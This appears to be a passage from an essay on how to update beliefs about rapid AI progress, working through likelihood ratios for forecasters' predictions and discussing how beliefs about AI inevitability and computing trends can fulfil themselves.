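Suppose we give rapid progress a 30% chance, and an extrapolator predicts it. If the extrapolator had an 80% chance of predicting it whether or not it was coming, the likelihood ratio is 1 and our estimate stays at 30%. If the chance was 80% when rapid progress was coming and 40% when it wasn't, the ratio is 2 and our estimate rises to 46%. Learning that the prediction came from temperament or self-interest can lower the ratio to 1, which returns our estimate to 30% but gives us no reason to go below it.

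This applies to a person's bare opinion. If they also offer data or an argument, we can check those whatever their motives.

Beliefs about AI can also be self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini argue that governments and companies that consider advanced AI inevitable will race to build it first, and that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough of them believed it was. Similarly, investors who trust a trend in computing power pay for the chips that continue it. Someone who extrapolates the trend and invests enough money may therefore be right partly because they acted on their forecast.
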